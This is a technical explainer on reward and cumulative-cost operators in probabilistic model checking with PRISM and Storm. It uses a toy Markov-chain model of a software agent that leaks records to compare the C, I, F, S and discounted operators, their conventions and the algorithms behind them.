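# Reward and cumulative-cost operators in probabilistic model checking

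## What are rewards, Markov models and probabilistic temporal logics?

Probabilistic model checking is an automated method for calculating numerical properties of systems that behave partly at random. It can calculate, for instance, the chance that an airbag controller fails or the average energy a sensor network uses in an hour. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model and writes the property of interest in a formal language. A program called a model checker then computes whether the model has that property. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date the basic theory and algorithms to the 1980s. Their tool, PRISM, is among the most widely used. Storm, a later tool from RWTH Aachen University, also reads PRISM's modelling language.

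Many properties concern the probability of an event, such as a crash or a delivery within five milliseconds. Others concern a quantity that builds up while the system runs, such as energy, money, lost messages or harm. Reward operators are the part of the property language that deals with these quantities, and the term "reward" also covers costs. For example, they can express a cap on the total damage a software agent may do during a job. Stating this cap exactly requires a model of the agent, a logic for describing its runs, and a way to assign numbers to what happens in them.

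### Markov models

The simplest model is the discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC. It has a set of states, including an initial state, and a table P whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step. The entries for each s add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. Labels mark the states in which some basic fact holds, such as "the system has failed".

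For example, a software agent working on confidential records may leak some of them during the job. It starts in the state `work`.

| From | to `work` | to `leak` | to `done` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `work` | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `leak` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `done` | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After a leak, the agent goes straight back to work. The state `done` is absorbing, which means that an agent never leaves it after entering. Each visit to `leak` has a cost of 1.

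A run, also called a path, is an infinite sequence of states that the chain can pass through. The probability that a run begins with a given series of steps is the product of those steps' probabilities. For example, the probability that the agent works for two steps, leaks, works again and then finishes is 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.008. This is the total probability of all infinite runs that begin this way. A standard construction extends the probabilities of such sets of runs to every event expressible in the logics below. Any numerical quantity defined for each run, such as its number of leaks, then has an expected value, which is its average over all runs weighted by probability.

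A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) has no fixed time steps. Each possible move has a rate and happens after a random delay, exponentially distributed with that rate. If several moves are possible, the one with the shortest delay happens. *Automated Performance and Dependability Evaluation Using Model Checking* (Baier, Haverkort and colleagues, 2002) uses the example of a computer with three processors and a voter that takes the majority of their results. Each processor fails at rate λ per hour, the voter fails at rate ν, and a repair crew fixes processors one at a time at rate μ. With two processors working, three things can happen next: another processor fails (rate 2λ), the crew completes a repair (μ), or the voter fails (ν). The total rate of leaving the state is E = 2λ + μ + ν, so the probability of leaving within t hours is 1 − e^(−E·t), and the probability that the next event is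 the repair is μ/E.

In DTMCs and CTMCs, every transition is random. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. In each state, a policy (also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary) picks one of the available actions, and the next state is then random, with probabilities that depend on the action. Kwiatkowska and her co-authors illustrate the difference with a robot on a grid of six squares, which picks its direction at random in the DTMC. In the MDP, it can choose to go east or south from the starting square, though obstacles may still push it somewhere else. The choices in an MDP can represent a designer's decisions, a user's inputs, an attacker's moves, or something the modeller does not know. An MDP with a fixed policy behaves as a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain.

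### Asking for a probability

Temporal logics are languages for statements about the order and timing of events. An older one, CTL (computation tree logic), applies to systems without probabilities, and its formulas claim that some run, or every run, has a certain property. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson replaced these two quantifiers with a bound on probability. The result is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, whose formulas come in two sorts:

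- State formulas are true or false in a state: φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈p [ψ]
- Path formulas are true or false of a run: ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ

Here a is a label, ⋈ stands for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, and p is a number between 0 and 1. X φ means that φ holds in the next state. φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") means that φ₂ holds at some point and φ₁ holds at every step before it. The version with ≤k requires φ₂ to hold within k steps. F φ ("eventually φ") is a common abbreviation for true U φ. P⋈p [ψ] holds in a state if the probability that a run starting there satisfies ψ is within the bound ⋈p.

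For the agent one might write

P≥0.4 [ ¬leak U≤10 done ]

which reads aloud as: "with probability at least 0.4, the agent finishes within ten steps and leaks nothing before it does." In the state `work` this is true. The agent must stay at work for some number of steps, fewer than ten, and then finish, so the probability is 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹), or about 0.446.

P≥1 [F done] means that the agent reaches `done` with probability 1, which is weaker than the CTL claim that every run reaches `done`. The CTL claim is false because the agent could stay in `work` forever. But the probability of n further steps in `work` is 0.8ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, and the probability that the agent avoids `done` forever by leaking is also 0. So P≥1 [F done] is true. For a probabilistic system, people usually care about this claim.

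The counterpart for continuous time is CSL, continuous stochastic logic. In *Verifying Continuous Time Markov Chains* (1996), Aziz, Sanwal and colleagues gave a logic for CTMCs and presented a proof, using algebraic and transcendental number theory, that the verification problem is decidable. Baier, Haverkort, Hermanns and Katoen extended CSL in *Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains* (2003) and gave approximate numerical algorithms for it. In CSL, the bound on "until" is an interval of real time. For the computer with three processors, P≤0.01 [ (up3 ∨ up2) U[0,10] down ] means that the probability of the voter failing within ten hours, with at least two processors working until then, is at most 0.01. The extended logic also has a long-run operator, S. The formula S≥0.99 (up3 ∨ up2) means that, in the long run, at least two processors work at least 99% of the time.

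A model checker takes a model and a property as input. A realistic model may have millions of states, so engineers usually write a short program in a modelling language, and the tool generates the states from it. If the property contains a bound, the answer is yes or no. PRISM also accepts a question mark in place of the bound, as in P=? [F done], and returns the computed value, which is often more useful. Either kind of answer applies to the real system only as far as the model resembles it.

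### Counting and adding up

The query P=? [F leak] computes the probability that the agent ever leaks. It returns 0.5 because the agent is as likely to go from `work` to `leak` as to `done`, and staying in `work` only delays that move. If an operator shuts the agent down at its first leak, so that `leak` leads to `done` instead of back to `work`, the query still returns 0.5, although the average number of leaks falls by half.

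PCTL has no variable for keeping a count, and neither does the chain, because `work` after nine leaks is the same state as `work` at the start. PRISM also accepts linear temporal logic inside the P operator, where temporal operators can nest freely, and there F (leak ∧ X F leak) means "at least two leaks". In the original example its probability is 1/4. "At least three leaks" needs another level of nesting and has probability 1/8. Finding the average number of leaks this way would take infinitely many formulas, one for each term of the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. If a leaked medical file counts as 50 units of damage and a leaked address as 1, a formula for "total damage of at most 100" also has to spell out every combination within the limit. A modeller can instead build a counter into the states, but this makes the model larger.

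A reward structure adds numerical values to a model without changing its behaviour. For a DTMC, it is a pair of functions r = (r_S, r_T), where the state reward r_S assigns a non-negative number to each state and the transition reward r_T assigns one to each transition between states. In an MDP, the second function instead assigns a number to each choice of action in a state.

Here is the agent in PRISM's language, with its reward structure at the end:

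```
dtmc

module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = work, 1 = leak, 2 = done
  [] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> (s'=0);
  [] s=2 -> (s'=2);
endmodule

label "leak" = (s=1);
label "done" = (s=2);

rewards "leaks"
  s=1 : 1;
endrewards
```

Each line of a `rewards` block has a condition on the left of the colon and a number on the right. According to PRISM's *Costs and rewards*, a state that meets no condition has a reward of zero, and a state that meets several has the sum of their rewards. A line that begins with an action name in square brackets assigns the reward to transitions with that name, so `[fail] true : 1;` counts failures. A model can have several named reward structures, such as one for leaks and one for elapsed time. PRISM takes the term "reward" from the classical literature on MDPs and uses it even for something like a leak, but the number can equally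 represent a cost.

The same block means something different in a CTMC. In a DTMC the agent earns the state reward once for each step it spends in the state, so a visit to `leak`, which lasts exactly one step, adds 1. In a CTMC a state reward is a rate per unit of time, so a visit adds the reward multiplied by the length of the stay. For example, Baier and colleagues give their three-processor computer a maintenance cost of c for each broken processor. Two hours with one processor broken, followed by half an hour with two broken, cost 2·c + 0.5·2c = 3c. If the agent were a CTMC and an average visit to `leak` lasted half an hour, the block above would add 0.5 per leak on average, with time measured in hours. To add 1 for each leak whatever its duration, the modeller has to put the reward on a transition, such as the one that leaves `leak`. Some authors call transition rewards "instantaneous"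 rewards, but in PRISM's property language an instantaneous reward is the state reward at one chosen moment.

Once a model has rewards, a property can refer to them through the R operator, which works much like P. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, such a property generally consists of the letter R, a bound or a question mark, and a description in brackets of which reward to take. For example, `R{"leaks"}<=2 [ F "done" ]` means that the expected number of leaks before the agent finishes is at most 2.

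### Where reward logics came from

Engineers attached rewards to Markov chains long before anyone put them into a logic. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, designers of fault-tolerant computers needed to evaluate machines that kept running at reduced speed after a part had failed. Classifying such a machine only as up or down did not capture this reduced performance. John Meyer's performability measures how well a system performs over a finite period, including the effects of failures and repairs. Its usual model is a CTMC with state rewards, known as a Markov reward model. The choice of rewards determines what is measured. For the three-processor computer, Baier and colleagues list one reward structure that assigns 1 to every state except the failed one, which measures availability, and another that uses the number of working processors as a degree of trustworthiness.

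Analysts had good tools for describing models, but they stated measures informally or rebuilt the model by hand for each new question, for instance to add up rewards only in certain states. In response, Baier, Haverkort, Hermanns and Katoen introduced a reward logic for continuous time in 2000, which grew into CSRL, the continuous stochastic reward logic. CSRL adds a second interval to the "until" operator. A run satisfies φ₁ U^I_J φ₂ if it reaches φ₂ at a time in I with an accumulated reward in J, and φ₁ holds until then. A formula can therefore require that, with probability at least 0.95, the accumulated cost after 60 hours is at most 200.

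They also found that the roles of reward and time can be swapped. If a state has total exit rate E and a positive reward rate ρ, the reward earned on one visit is exponentially distributed with rate E/ρ. Dividing the rates out of every state by that state's reward rate therefore gives an ordinary CTMC in which elapsed time represents the reward accumulated in the original chain. A formula that bounds only the reward becomes a CSL formula about this second chain, which existing algorithms can check.

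In 2003, PRCTL brought constraints on expected and accumulated rewards to PCTL and discrete-time models. Its first demonstration was a cost model of zeroconf, a protocol that lets devices on an improvised network assign themselves addresses.

CSRL places its reward limit inside the P operator, where it applies to single runs, whereas PRISM's R operator bounds an average over runs. PRISM first partly supported costs and rewards in a development version of 7 October 2004. A version released thirteen days later could compute the expected reward up to a target for DTMCs, CTMCs and MDPs, though not all of its engines could do this for MDPs. For CTMCs, it could also compute the expected reward up to a time limit, at one instant and in the long run. PRISM added named reward structures in November 2006, step-limited rewards for DTMCs in February 2008 and for MDPs in 2014, and total rewards over an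 infinite run for DTMCs in 2015.

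## What does each reward operator measure?

Every query with the R operator computes an expected value. Each reward operator has its own way of assigning a number to every run of the model, and the query returns the mean of that number over all runs from the starting state.

Some notation keeps the definitions short. In a DTMC, write g_i for the reward that a run s₀ s₁ s₂ … earns in step i, counting from 0:

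g_i = r_S(s_i) + r_T(s_i, s_{i+1})

For the agent, g_i is 1 if it is in `leak` at time i and 0 otherwise. Let π_i(s) be the probability that the chain is in state s at time i, and let ρ(s) be the expected reward of one step from s:

ρ(s) = r_S(s) + Σ_{s′} P(s, s′) · r_T(s, s′)

Once a policy has fixed an MDP's choices, the reward formulas for DTMCs apply to the induced Markov chain, so MDPs need no separate definitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) attaches each reward to a state-action pair and treats a DTMC as an MDP with one choice per state. A query about the MDP itself, written `Rmin=?` or `Rmax=?`, returns the smallest or largest value over all policies.

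For continuous time the agent needs rates. Suppose that while at work it leaks at a rate of 0.1 per hour and finishes at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and that a leak lasts half an hour on average, which means that the agent leaves `leak` at rate 2. A stay of t_i hours in state s_i earns t_i · r_S(s_i), plus the reward of the transition that ends it. The expected reward per hour in s is then

ρ(s) = r_S(s) + Σ_{s′} q(s, s′) · r_T(s, s′)

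where q(s, s′) is the rate of the move from s to s′. As before, the state reward on `leak` measures hours spent leaking, and a reward of 1 on the transition out of `leak` counts leaks.

### Up to a time limit: C≤t

The cumulative reward of a run up to time t is g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{t−1}. Its expectation is the sum of the expected rewards of the separate steps:

E[C≤t] = Σ_{i=0}^{t−1} Σ_s π_i(s) · ρ(s)

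Calculating this for the agent requires the probability of being in `leak` at each time. At time 1 this is 0.1. At time 2 it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, because the agent must first stay at work. The agent is at work at time 2 with probability 0.74 (0.64 from staying twice and 0.1 from returning after a leak), so the probability of being in `leak` at time 3 is 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.074. Adding the probabilities up to times 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.1 for `R{"leaks"}=? [ C<=2 ]`, 0.18 for `C<=3` and 0.254 for `C<=4`.

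The limit is easy to misread by one step. `C<=1` covers only step 0, so it returns 0 even though that step may take the agent into `leak` at time 1. To count every leak that has started by time t, a modeller needs `C<=t+1`.

In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum:

E[C≤t] = ∫₀ᵗ Σ_s π_u(s) · ρ(s) du

Over ten hours, the continuous agent spends an average of about 0.30 hours leaking and completes an average of about 0.60 leaks. The limit t can be any non-negative real number here, whereas a DTMC or an MDP needs a whole number of steps. PRISM's manual illustrates the operator with a disk-drive controller whose request queue can fill up. If each lost request has a reward of 1, `R=? [ C<=15.5 ]` gives the expected number of requests lost within 15.5 time units.

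This operator suits any system with a fixed period of operation, such as a shift or a battery charge, but its value depends heavily on the length of that period. For the agent, `C<=10` is about 0.577 and `C<=50` about 0.990, so a ten-step limit covers little more than half of the leaks expected over the whole job. The value also does not distinguish early leaks from late ones. An agent that always leaked once in the first minute would score the same as one that always did so just before the deadline.

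### At one moment: I=t

The instantaneous reward is the state reward of whichever state the run occupies at time t. Earlier states contribute nothing, and neither do transition rewards:

E[I=t] = Σ_s π_t(s) · r_S(s)

The same formula works in discrete and continuous time. For the agent, the values are the probabilities just calculated: 0.1 for `I=1`, 0.08 for `I=2` and 0.074 for `I=3`. In the continuous version, `I=10` returns about 0.019, the probability that the agent is leaking at the end of the tenth hour.

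The instantaneous operator `I=t` suits quantities that have a level at each moment, such as queue length or the number of working processors. In the disk-drive example, the state reward can be the current queue length, and `R<4.4 [ I=100 ]` then holds if the expected length after exactly 100 time units is below 4.4.

In a CTMC, the meaning of a state reward depends on the operator. If the reward is the queue length, `I=100` gives its level at time 100. `C<=100` treats the same number as a rate and accumulates it up to time 100, which gives the total time that all requests together spend waiting. The first is measured in requests and the second in requests multiplied by time, so a limit chosen for one makes no sense for the other.

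The accumulated total can be large even if I=t is low at every moment. The agent never has more than a 0.1 chance of being in `leak`, yet it leaks once per job on average. For state rewards in discrete time, C≤t is exactly the sum of the instantaneous rewards at times 0 to t − 1, so the 0.254 above is 0 + 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.074. One instantaneous value therefore provides very little information about accumulated harm, unless the modeller has included the running total in the state so that I=t can measure it.

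### Until a target, or for ever: F and C

Often the natural end point is an event. The reachability reward F φ of a run is the reward accumulated before the run first enters a state that satisfies φ. If it does so at step k, the value is g₀ + … + g_{k−1}, and if it starts in such a state, the value is 0. When every starting state under consideration reaches φ with probability 1, the expectations x_s satisfy one linear equation per state:

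- x_s = 0 if s satisfies φ
- x_s = ρ(s) + Σ_{s′} P(s, s′) · x_{s′} otherwise

For `R{"leaks"}=? [ F "done" ]` the equations are x_work = 0.8·x_work + 0.1·x_leak and x_leak = 1 + x_work. They give x_work = 1 and x_leak = 2. The agent therefore leaks once per job on average, and an agent that is already leaking has an expected count of two before it finishes. (How the tools solve millions of such equations is a question of algorithms, which comes next.)

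Whether `R{"leaks"}<=1.5 [ F "done" ]` holds depends on the starting state. It is true in `work` and false in `leak`. By default, PRISM reports a bounded property only for the initial state. To check all reachable states, the user wraps the formula in a filter. The filtered version, `filter(forall, R{"leaks"}<=1.5 [ F "done" ])`, is false.

For a CTMC, the first term of the equation becomes ρ(s)/E(s), the expected reward of one visit to s, where E(s) is the total rate of leaving s. P(s, s′) is the probability that the next move goes to s′. The continuous agent has one expected leak before it finishes, and a leak lasts half an hour on average, so its expected time spent leaking is half an hour.

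F is probably most often used to measure expected time. With a reward structure that gives every state 1, it counts the steps to reach `done`, which the discrete agent does in 11 on average (ten at work and one leaking). In PRISM the modeller has to write that structure. Storm's *Properties* describes a T operator that measures expected time without one in continuous-time models. For the continuous agent, `T=? [ F "done" ]` is 10.5 hours.

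The total reward C has no end point. It is the infinite sum g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + …, and its expectation is the limit of E[C≤t] as t grows. Here the expectation is 1, the same as for F "done", because the agent earns nothing after it finishes. Suppose each finished job leaves a file on an open server, at a cost of 0.01 per step for as long as it stays there. F "done" still returns 1, but C is infinite. The choice of target therefore determines which consequences count, and F omits costs that arrive after the target without warning.

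C is finite only if runs eventually stop earning reward, or earn it so rarely that the expected total converges. In a finite Markov chain, this means the chain must settle, with probability 1, in states with no reward. If a disk controller runs indefinitely and keeps losing requests, C is infinite whatever the loss rate, so it cannot be used to compare a good controller with a bad one.

Neither operator shows how the reward is spread over time or over runs. The agent leaks in half of its runs, but it has the same average as an agent that leaks exactly once in every job.

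### Until a sequence of events has happened

PRISM also accepts a formula of co-safe linear temporal logic as the target after R, and adds up reward until the run first satisfies it. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps, whatever happens later. For example, "the agent leaks and later finishes" is co-safe, but "the agent never leaks" is not, because no finite part of a run can establish it. To keep the check for co-safety simple, PRISM uses only syntax and accepts formulas whose temporal operators are F, U and X, but not G ("always").

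Consider

`R{"leaks"}=? [ F ("leak" & F "done") ]`

In the original model the answer is infinity, because half of all jobs finish without a leak, after which the formula can no longer be satisfied. The answer becomes finite if the agent takes a new job after each one, so that `done` leads back to `work` with probability 1 and some job eventually contains a leak. The sum then runs until the end of the first such job. Its expected value is 2, because after the first leak the agent causes one more on average before finishing. The average is therefore one leak per job across all jobs, and two across jobs with at least one leak. Plain reachability cannot express this query without an extra variable that records whether a leak has occurred.

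In an MDP, the same construction can combine an expected reward with a restriction on which states may be visited. The manual's example is `Rmin=? [ loc!=4 U loc=1 ]`, the least expected reward accumulated until, say, a robot reaches location 1 without passing through location 4. If no policy achieves this with probability 1, the answer is again infinity.

### The long-run average

Systems that never stop need a rate. The long-run average reward is the accumulated reward divided by elapsed time, as time goes to infinity:

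E[S] = lim_{t→∞} (1/t) · E[C≤t]

The long-run average reward operator is S in PRISM and LRA in Storm. In a finite Markov chain, the limit always exists and equals Σ_s π(s) · ρ(s), where π(s) is now the long-run fraction of time in s, averaged over runs. The standard use is measuring power consumption, where `R<=0.7 [ S ]` holds if the long-run average power is at most 0.7.

For the original agent, the long-run average is 0. The agent finishes with probability 1 and never leaks again, so its finite number of leaks divided by the elapsed time tends to 0. The average would still be 0 if the agent leaked ten thousand records before finishing, so a long-run average is the wrong measure for anything that ends.

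If `done` restarts the job, an average cycle has ten steps at work, one in `leak` and one in `done`, so the long-run average is 1/12 of a leak per step. For the continuous agent, with an average pause of one hour between jobs, a cycle lasts 11.5 hours on average, so the agent leaks about 0.087 times per hour. Multiplying the long-run rate by the length of a period gives a fair estimate of C≤t when the period is long. The estimate is less reliable near the start. For the first three steps, it gives 0.25 leaks, while the exact expected number is 0.18.

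A chain may also settle into one of several permanent regimes. If half of all deployments end up never leaking and the other half end up leaking every tenth step, S returns the average rate, 0.05, even though each deployment's long-run rate is either 0 or 0.1.

### Discounted rewards

PRISM 4.11, first released on 9 October 2026, added discounted rewards for DTMCs and MDPs. A discount factor d multiplies the reward of step i by dⁱ, so that later rewards count for less. The user writes the factor inside the operator, and it works with F, C≤t and C:

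- `R{"leaks"}=? [ F{discount=0.9} "done" ]`
- `R{"leaks"}=? [ C{discount=0.9}<=4 ]`
- `R{"leaks"}=? [ C{discount=0.9} ]`

For the version with a time limit, the expectation is

E[ Σ_{i=0}^{t−1} dⁱ · g_i ]

and with d = 1 it is the ordinary cumulative reward. For the agent with d = 0.9 and four steps, the three possible leaks contribute 0.9 × 0.1, 0.81 × 0.08 and 0.729 × 0.074, or about 0.209 in all, compared with 0.254 without the discount.

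The discounted total x from `work` satisfies x = 0.9 × (0.8·x + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9·x) + 0.1 × 0), where the inner 0.9 accounts for the extra step from `leak` back to `work`. This gives x = 0.09/0.199, or about 0.452. The result can also be read as the undiscounted total for an agent that has a 0.1 probability of being switched off after each step, since it survives to step i with probability 0.9ⁱ.

Unlike C, the discounted total is finite for any finite model with d below 1, which makes it convenient for systems that run forever. If no step's reward exceeds r, the discounted total is at most r/(1 − d). When `done` restarts the job, C becomes infinite, but the discounted total only rises from 0.452 to about 0.763.

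The drawback of discounting is that late events count for almost nothing. At d = 0.9, a leak at step 50 counts for about half a percent of an immediate one. This is right in some settings, such as when money earns interest or when the system may stop at any step. But a leaked medical file does the patient no less damage if the agent leaks it later. A low discounted total may mean few leaks or late ones, and you can't tell which from the total alone.

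### Conventions that change the answer

F leaves out the target state's own reward, so it undercounts when the target is the event being counted. In the model with restarts, the agent eventually leaks with probability 1, but `R{"leaks"}=? [ F "leak" ]` returns 0 because the sum stops on arrival in `leak`, before that state's reward is added. One remedy is to end the sum a step later. `R{"leaks"}=? [ F ("leak" & X s=0) ]` accumulates reward until the agent is back at work after a leak, and returns 1. Making `leak` an absorbing state and using C would overcount, because the agent would accumulate another 1 at every step and a single leak would give an infinite total.

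PRISM also requires rewards to be non-negative for every operator except I=t. An infinite sum of non-negative numbers always has a value, even if it is infinity, but a sum with mixed signs may not have one. For example, if a system alternately earns 1 and −1, its running total switches between 1 and 0 without settling. I=t doesn't sum rewards over time, so state rewards can be negative, for example when they represent a bank balance.

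One consequence is that a single reward structure cannot set benefits against harms. A modeller who wants to subtract a point for each record that the agent recovers needs a second structure, perhaps named "recovered", and can then subtract one result from the other:

`R{"leaks"}=? [ C<=10 ] - R{"recovered"}=? [ C<=10 ]`

PRISM has accepted arithmetic on query results since 2009. Subtracting one expected reward from another is sound in a Markov chain, because the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations. It is not sound in an MDP, because different policies may give the largest value of one reward structure and the smallest value of the other.

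Naming the structure also matters because PRISM uses the first one in the model file when a property doesn't specify one. If someone later inserts a structure for elapsed time above "leaks", every property that doesn't name a structure will silently become a property about time.

The convention with the largest effect is that F φ returns infinity if the probability of reaching φ is below 1, however little reward the runs earn. The example shows this if we add a state `stuck`, which has zero reward and which the agent can never leave. The agent now enters `stuck` from `work` with probability 0.01, and the probability of staying in `work` falls from 0.8 to 0.79. The agent then finishes with probability 10/11, so `R{"leaks"}=? [ F "done" ]` jumps from 1 to infinity. But the total reward C falls to 10/11 (about 0.909), because some runs get stuck before they have leaked as often as they otherwise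 would.

If the agent gets stuck with probability ε per working step, F "done" is infinite for any ε above zero, however small, while C is 0.1/(0.1 + ε), which tends to 1 as ε shrinks.

PRISM's FAQ describes this as a design choice in the property language, made because a run that never reaches its goal usually accumulates reward for ever. This is clearly correct when the reward is time, since a job that never finishes takes infinitely long. It suits leaks much less well, because a stuck agent does no further damage. For MDPs, the same choice means that the maximum expected reward is finite exactly when every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the minimum is finite exactly when some policy does.

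The convention is conservative when the property caps a harm. `R{"leaks"}<=2 [ F "done" ]` becomes false in the model with a dead end, which gives the modeller a reason to look for the runs that never reach `"done"`. With a lower bound, the convention is too lenient. If the reward counts completed subtasks, `R{"subtasks"}>=1000 [ F "done" ]` is true of an agent that might get stuck before completing any. The check that the FAQ recommends, `P=? [ F "done" ]`, is worth running alongside every reachability reward.

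Two repairs give a finite answer. The first is to use C, if the model earns no reward after the job ends. The second is to widen the target to include every way the job can end, as in `F ("done" | "stuck")`, which also returns 10/11. The same problem arises in the board game First Orchard, which the tutorial by Volk and colleagues models. Players roll a die to pick fruit and lose if a raven arrives before they have picked it all. Each roll earns a reward of 1, so the total reward counts rounds. Under PRISM's convention, the expected number of rounds until the players win is infinite, because the raven sometimes wins under any strategy. To give the expected length of a game, the target must include both outcomes.

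PLASMA Lab, which estimates values from simulated runs of limited length, differs from PRISM in how it treats runs that miss the target. According to its documentation, *Reward estimation for MDPs*, it assigns such a run the reward accumulated up to its last state. For the agent with a dead end, this convention gives about 10/11 when the limit on run length is high, whereas PRISM gives infinity.

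The three versions of the agent show how far apart the operators can move after a small change to the model:

| Query on "leaks" | Original | `done` restarts the job | With a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C<=4` | 0.254 | 0.264 | 0.251 |
| `I=3` | 0.074 | 0.084 | 0.072 |
| `F "done"` | 1 | 1 | infinity |
| `C` | 1 | infinity | 0.909 |
| `S` | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| `C{discount=0.9}` | 0.452 | 0.763 | 0.433 |

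### The operators in PRCTL, PRISM and Storm

PRCTL, which extended PCTL with expected rewards in 2003, has three expected-reward operators, whose letters differ from those in later tools. Y bounds the expected reward accumulated over the first n steps. C bounds the expected reward at step n, so it corresponds to PRISM's I, not its C. E bounds the expected average reward per step, either over the first n steps or in the long run. Each operator also takes a state formula and counts only the rewards of states that satisfy it. In PRISM, a modeller gets the same effect by writing the condition into the reward structure. PRCTL has no operator for the expected reward accumulated before reaching a target, but it has a version of "until" that limits the reward of a single run.

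The current versions are PRISM 4.11 and Storm 1.13.0, released on 16 May 2026. "All" in the table means DTMCs, CTMCs and MDPs.

| Expected quantity | PRCTL (DTMCs) | PRISM 4.11 | Storm 1.13.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward up to time t | Y | `C<=t`, all | `C<=t`, all |
| Reward at time t | C | `I=t`, all | `I=t`, all |
| Reward until a target | none | `F`, all | `F`, all |
| Reward until a co-safe formula holds | none | `F`, `U`, `X`, all | not in the property guide |
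| Total reward | none | `C`, all | not in the property guide |
| Long-run average | E | `S`, DTMCs and CTMCs | `LRA`, all |
| Discounted reward | none | `F`, `C<=t` and `C`, DTMCs and MDPs | not in the property guide |

The entry "not in the property guide" does not necessarily mean "unsupported". Storm's guide describes properties in PCTL and CSL, but the tool's home page also lists specifications in linear temporal logic, so the guide evidently doesn't cover everything Storm supports.

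The clearest practical difference between PRISM and Storm is that PRISM computes long-run averages, written S, only for DTMCs and CTMCs, while Storm also computes them for MDPs. For an agent that takes job after job, the Storm query `R{"leaks"}min=? [ LRA ]` computes the lowest leak rate that any policy can achieve. In PRISM, the nearest substitutes for an MDP are `C<=t` divided by t, for a large t, and the discounted total multiplied by 1 − d, for a discount factor d close to 1.

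## How do PRISM and Storm compute the values, and how accurate are they?

For models with millions of states, PRISM and Storm combine graph searches with numerical methods that usually give approximate values. These are normally close to the true values, but they can be far too low when a cost builds up slowly over a very long run.

### Algorithms for Markov chains

For a DTMC with a time limit, the tools multiply the matrix P by a vector again and again. To compute I=t they start from the state rewards, x₀ = r_S, and apply x_{i+1} = P·x_i a total of t times. Each entry of x_t is then the answer for one starting state. For the agent, with the states in the order `work`, `leak`, `done`, the vectors are

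(0, 1, 0) → (0.1, 0, 0) → (0.08, 0.1, 0) → (0.074, 0.08, 0)

The last vector contains the 0.074 that `I=3` returned earlier. For C≤t, the vector starts at zero and each round also adds the expected one-step reward, x_{i+1} = ρ + P·x_i. One round takes time proportional to m, the number of transitions with non-zero probability, so the whole computation takes time proportional to t·m.

For the reachability reward F, the tool first searches the graph for states that may never reach the target and gives them the value infinity. It searches backwards from the target to find the states that can reach it, then backwards from all the other states to find every state that might end up in one of them before reaching the target. In the agent with a dead end, the states with value infinity are `stuck`, `work` and `leak`. The search ignores the sizes of the probabilities, so it makes no rounding errors.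 The numerical methods need this search because the equation for `stuck` is x = 0 + x, which every number solves.

The remaining equations form a linear system with one solution. Gaussian elimination can take time proportional to n³ for n states, which is impractical for millions of states. PRISM's *Iterative Numerical Methods* lists methods that instead improve an estimate round by round. The power method inserts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations to get the next values. The Jacobi method first solves each state's equation for that state's own value. Gauss–Seidel does the same but uses each new value as soon as it is computed.

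The total reward C and the long-run average both depend on which bottom strongly connected component the chain ends up in. Such a component is a set of states that can all reach each other and that the chain cannot leave. If the chain can reach one and earn reward in it, C is infinite. Otherwise C is 0 inside every component, and linear equations give the values for the other states. For the long-run average, the tool computes each component's stationary distribution, the distribution π with π·P = π. It then multiplies each component's average reward by the probability of ending up there and adds the results. When `done` restarts the job, the whole agent is a single component, so its stationary distribution gives the long-run average directly.

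For a CTMC with a time limit, the tools use uniformisation. This replaces the different exit rates of the states with a single clock that ticks at a rate Λ at least as high as any of them. At each tick the chain moves from s to another state s′ with probability q(s, s′)/Λ and otherwise stays where it is. The number of ticks N up to time t has a Poisson distribution with mean Λ·t. If π⁽ᵏ⁾ is the distribution over states after k ticks, then

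E[C≤t] = (1/Λ) · Σ_{k≥0} Pr(N > k) · Σ_s π⁽ᵏ⁾(s) · ρ(s)

The continuous agent leaves `leak` at rate 2 per hour, so Λ can be 2. In ten hours the clock ticks 20 times on average, and the chance of more than 50 ticks is below one in ten million, so 50 matrix-vector products are enough. If an average leak lasted one second instead of half an hour, Λ would be 3,600 and the same query would need about 36,000 products, even though the agent would still make only a few moves.

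| Query | Method | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| `C<=t`, `I=t` in a DTMC | repeated products | t·m |
| `C<=t`, `I=t` in a CTMC | uniformisation | Λ·t·m |
| `F`, `C` | graph search, then linear equations | m for the search, m per round for the equations |
| `S` or `LRA` | components, stationary distributions, reaching probabilities | m for the search, m per round for the equations |

PRISM also has a faster variant for large CTMCs, called fast adaptive uniformisation. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, it keeps only the currently relevant states in memory and by default drops those whose probability is below 10⁻¹². Dropping them hardly affects a computed probability, but it can change an expected reward, because a very large reward can make an unlikely state matter. For example, a state with probability 10⁻¹³ and a reward of 10¹² contributes 0.1 to the expected reward,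 which may be lost.

### Value iteration and its stopping rule

In an MDP each equation contains a minimum or maximum over the available actions, so the system is no longer linear. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists linear programming, policy iteration and value iteration as the standard techniques, and says that the tools mostly use value iteration because it is fast and scales well. Starting from zero, each round computes

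x_{k+1}(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · x_k(s′) ]

or the same with a minimum, while target states stay at 0. After k rounds, x_k is the best expected reward over the first k steps. The true value is the limit as k grows, so the tool has to decide when to stop.

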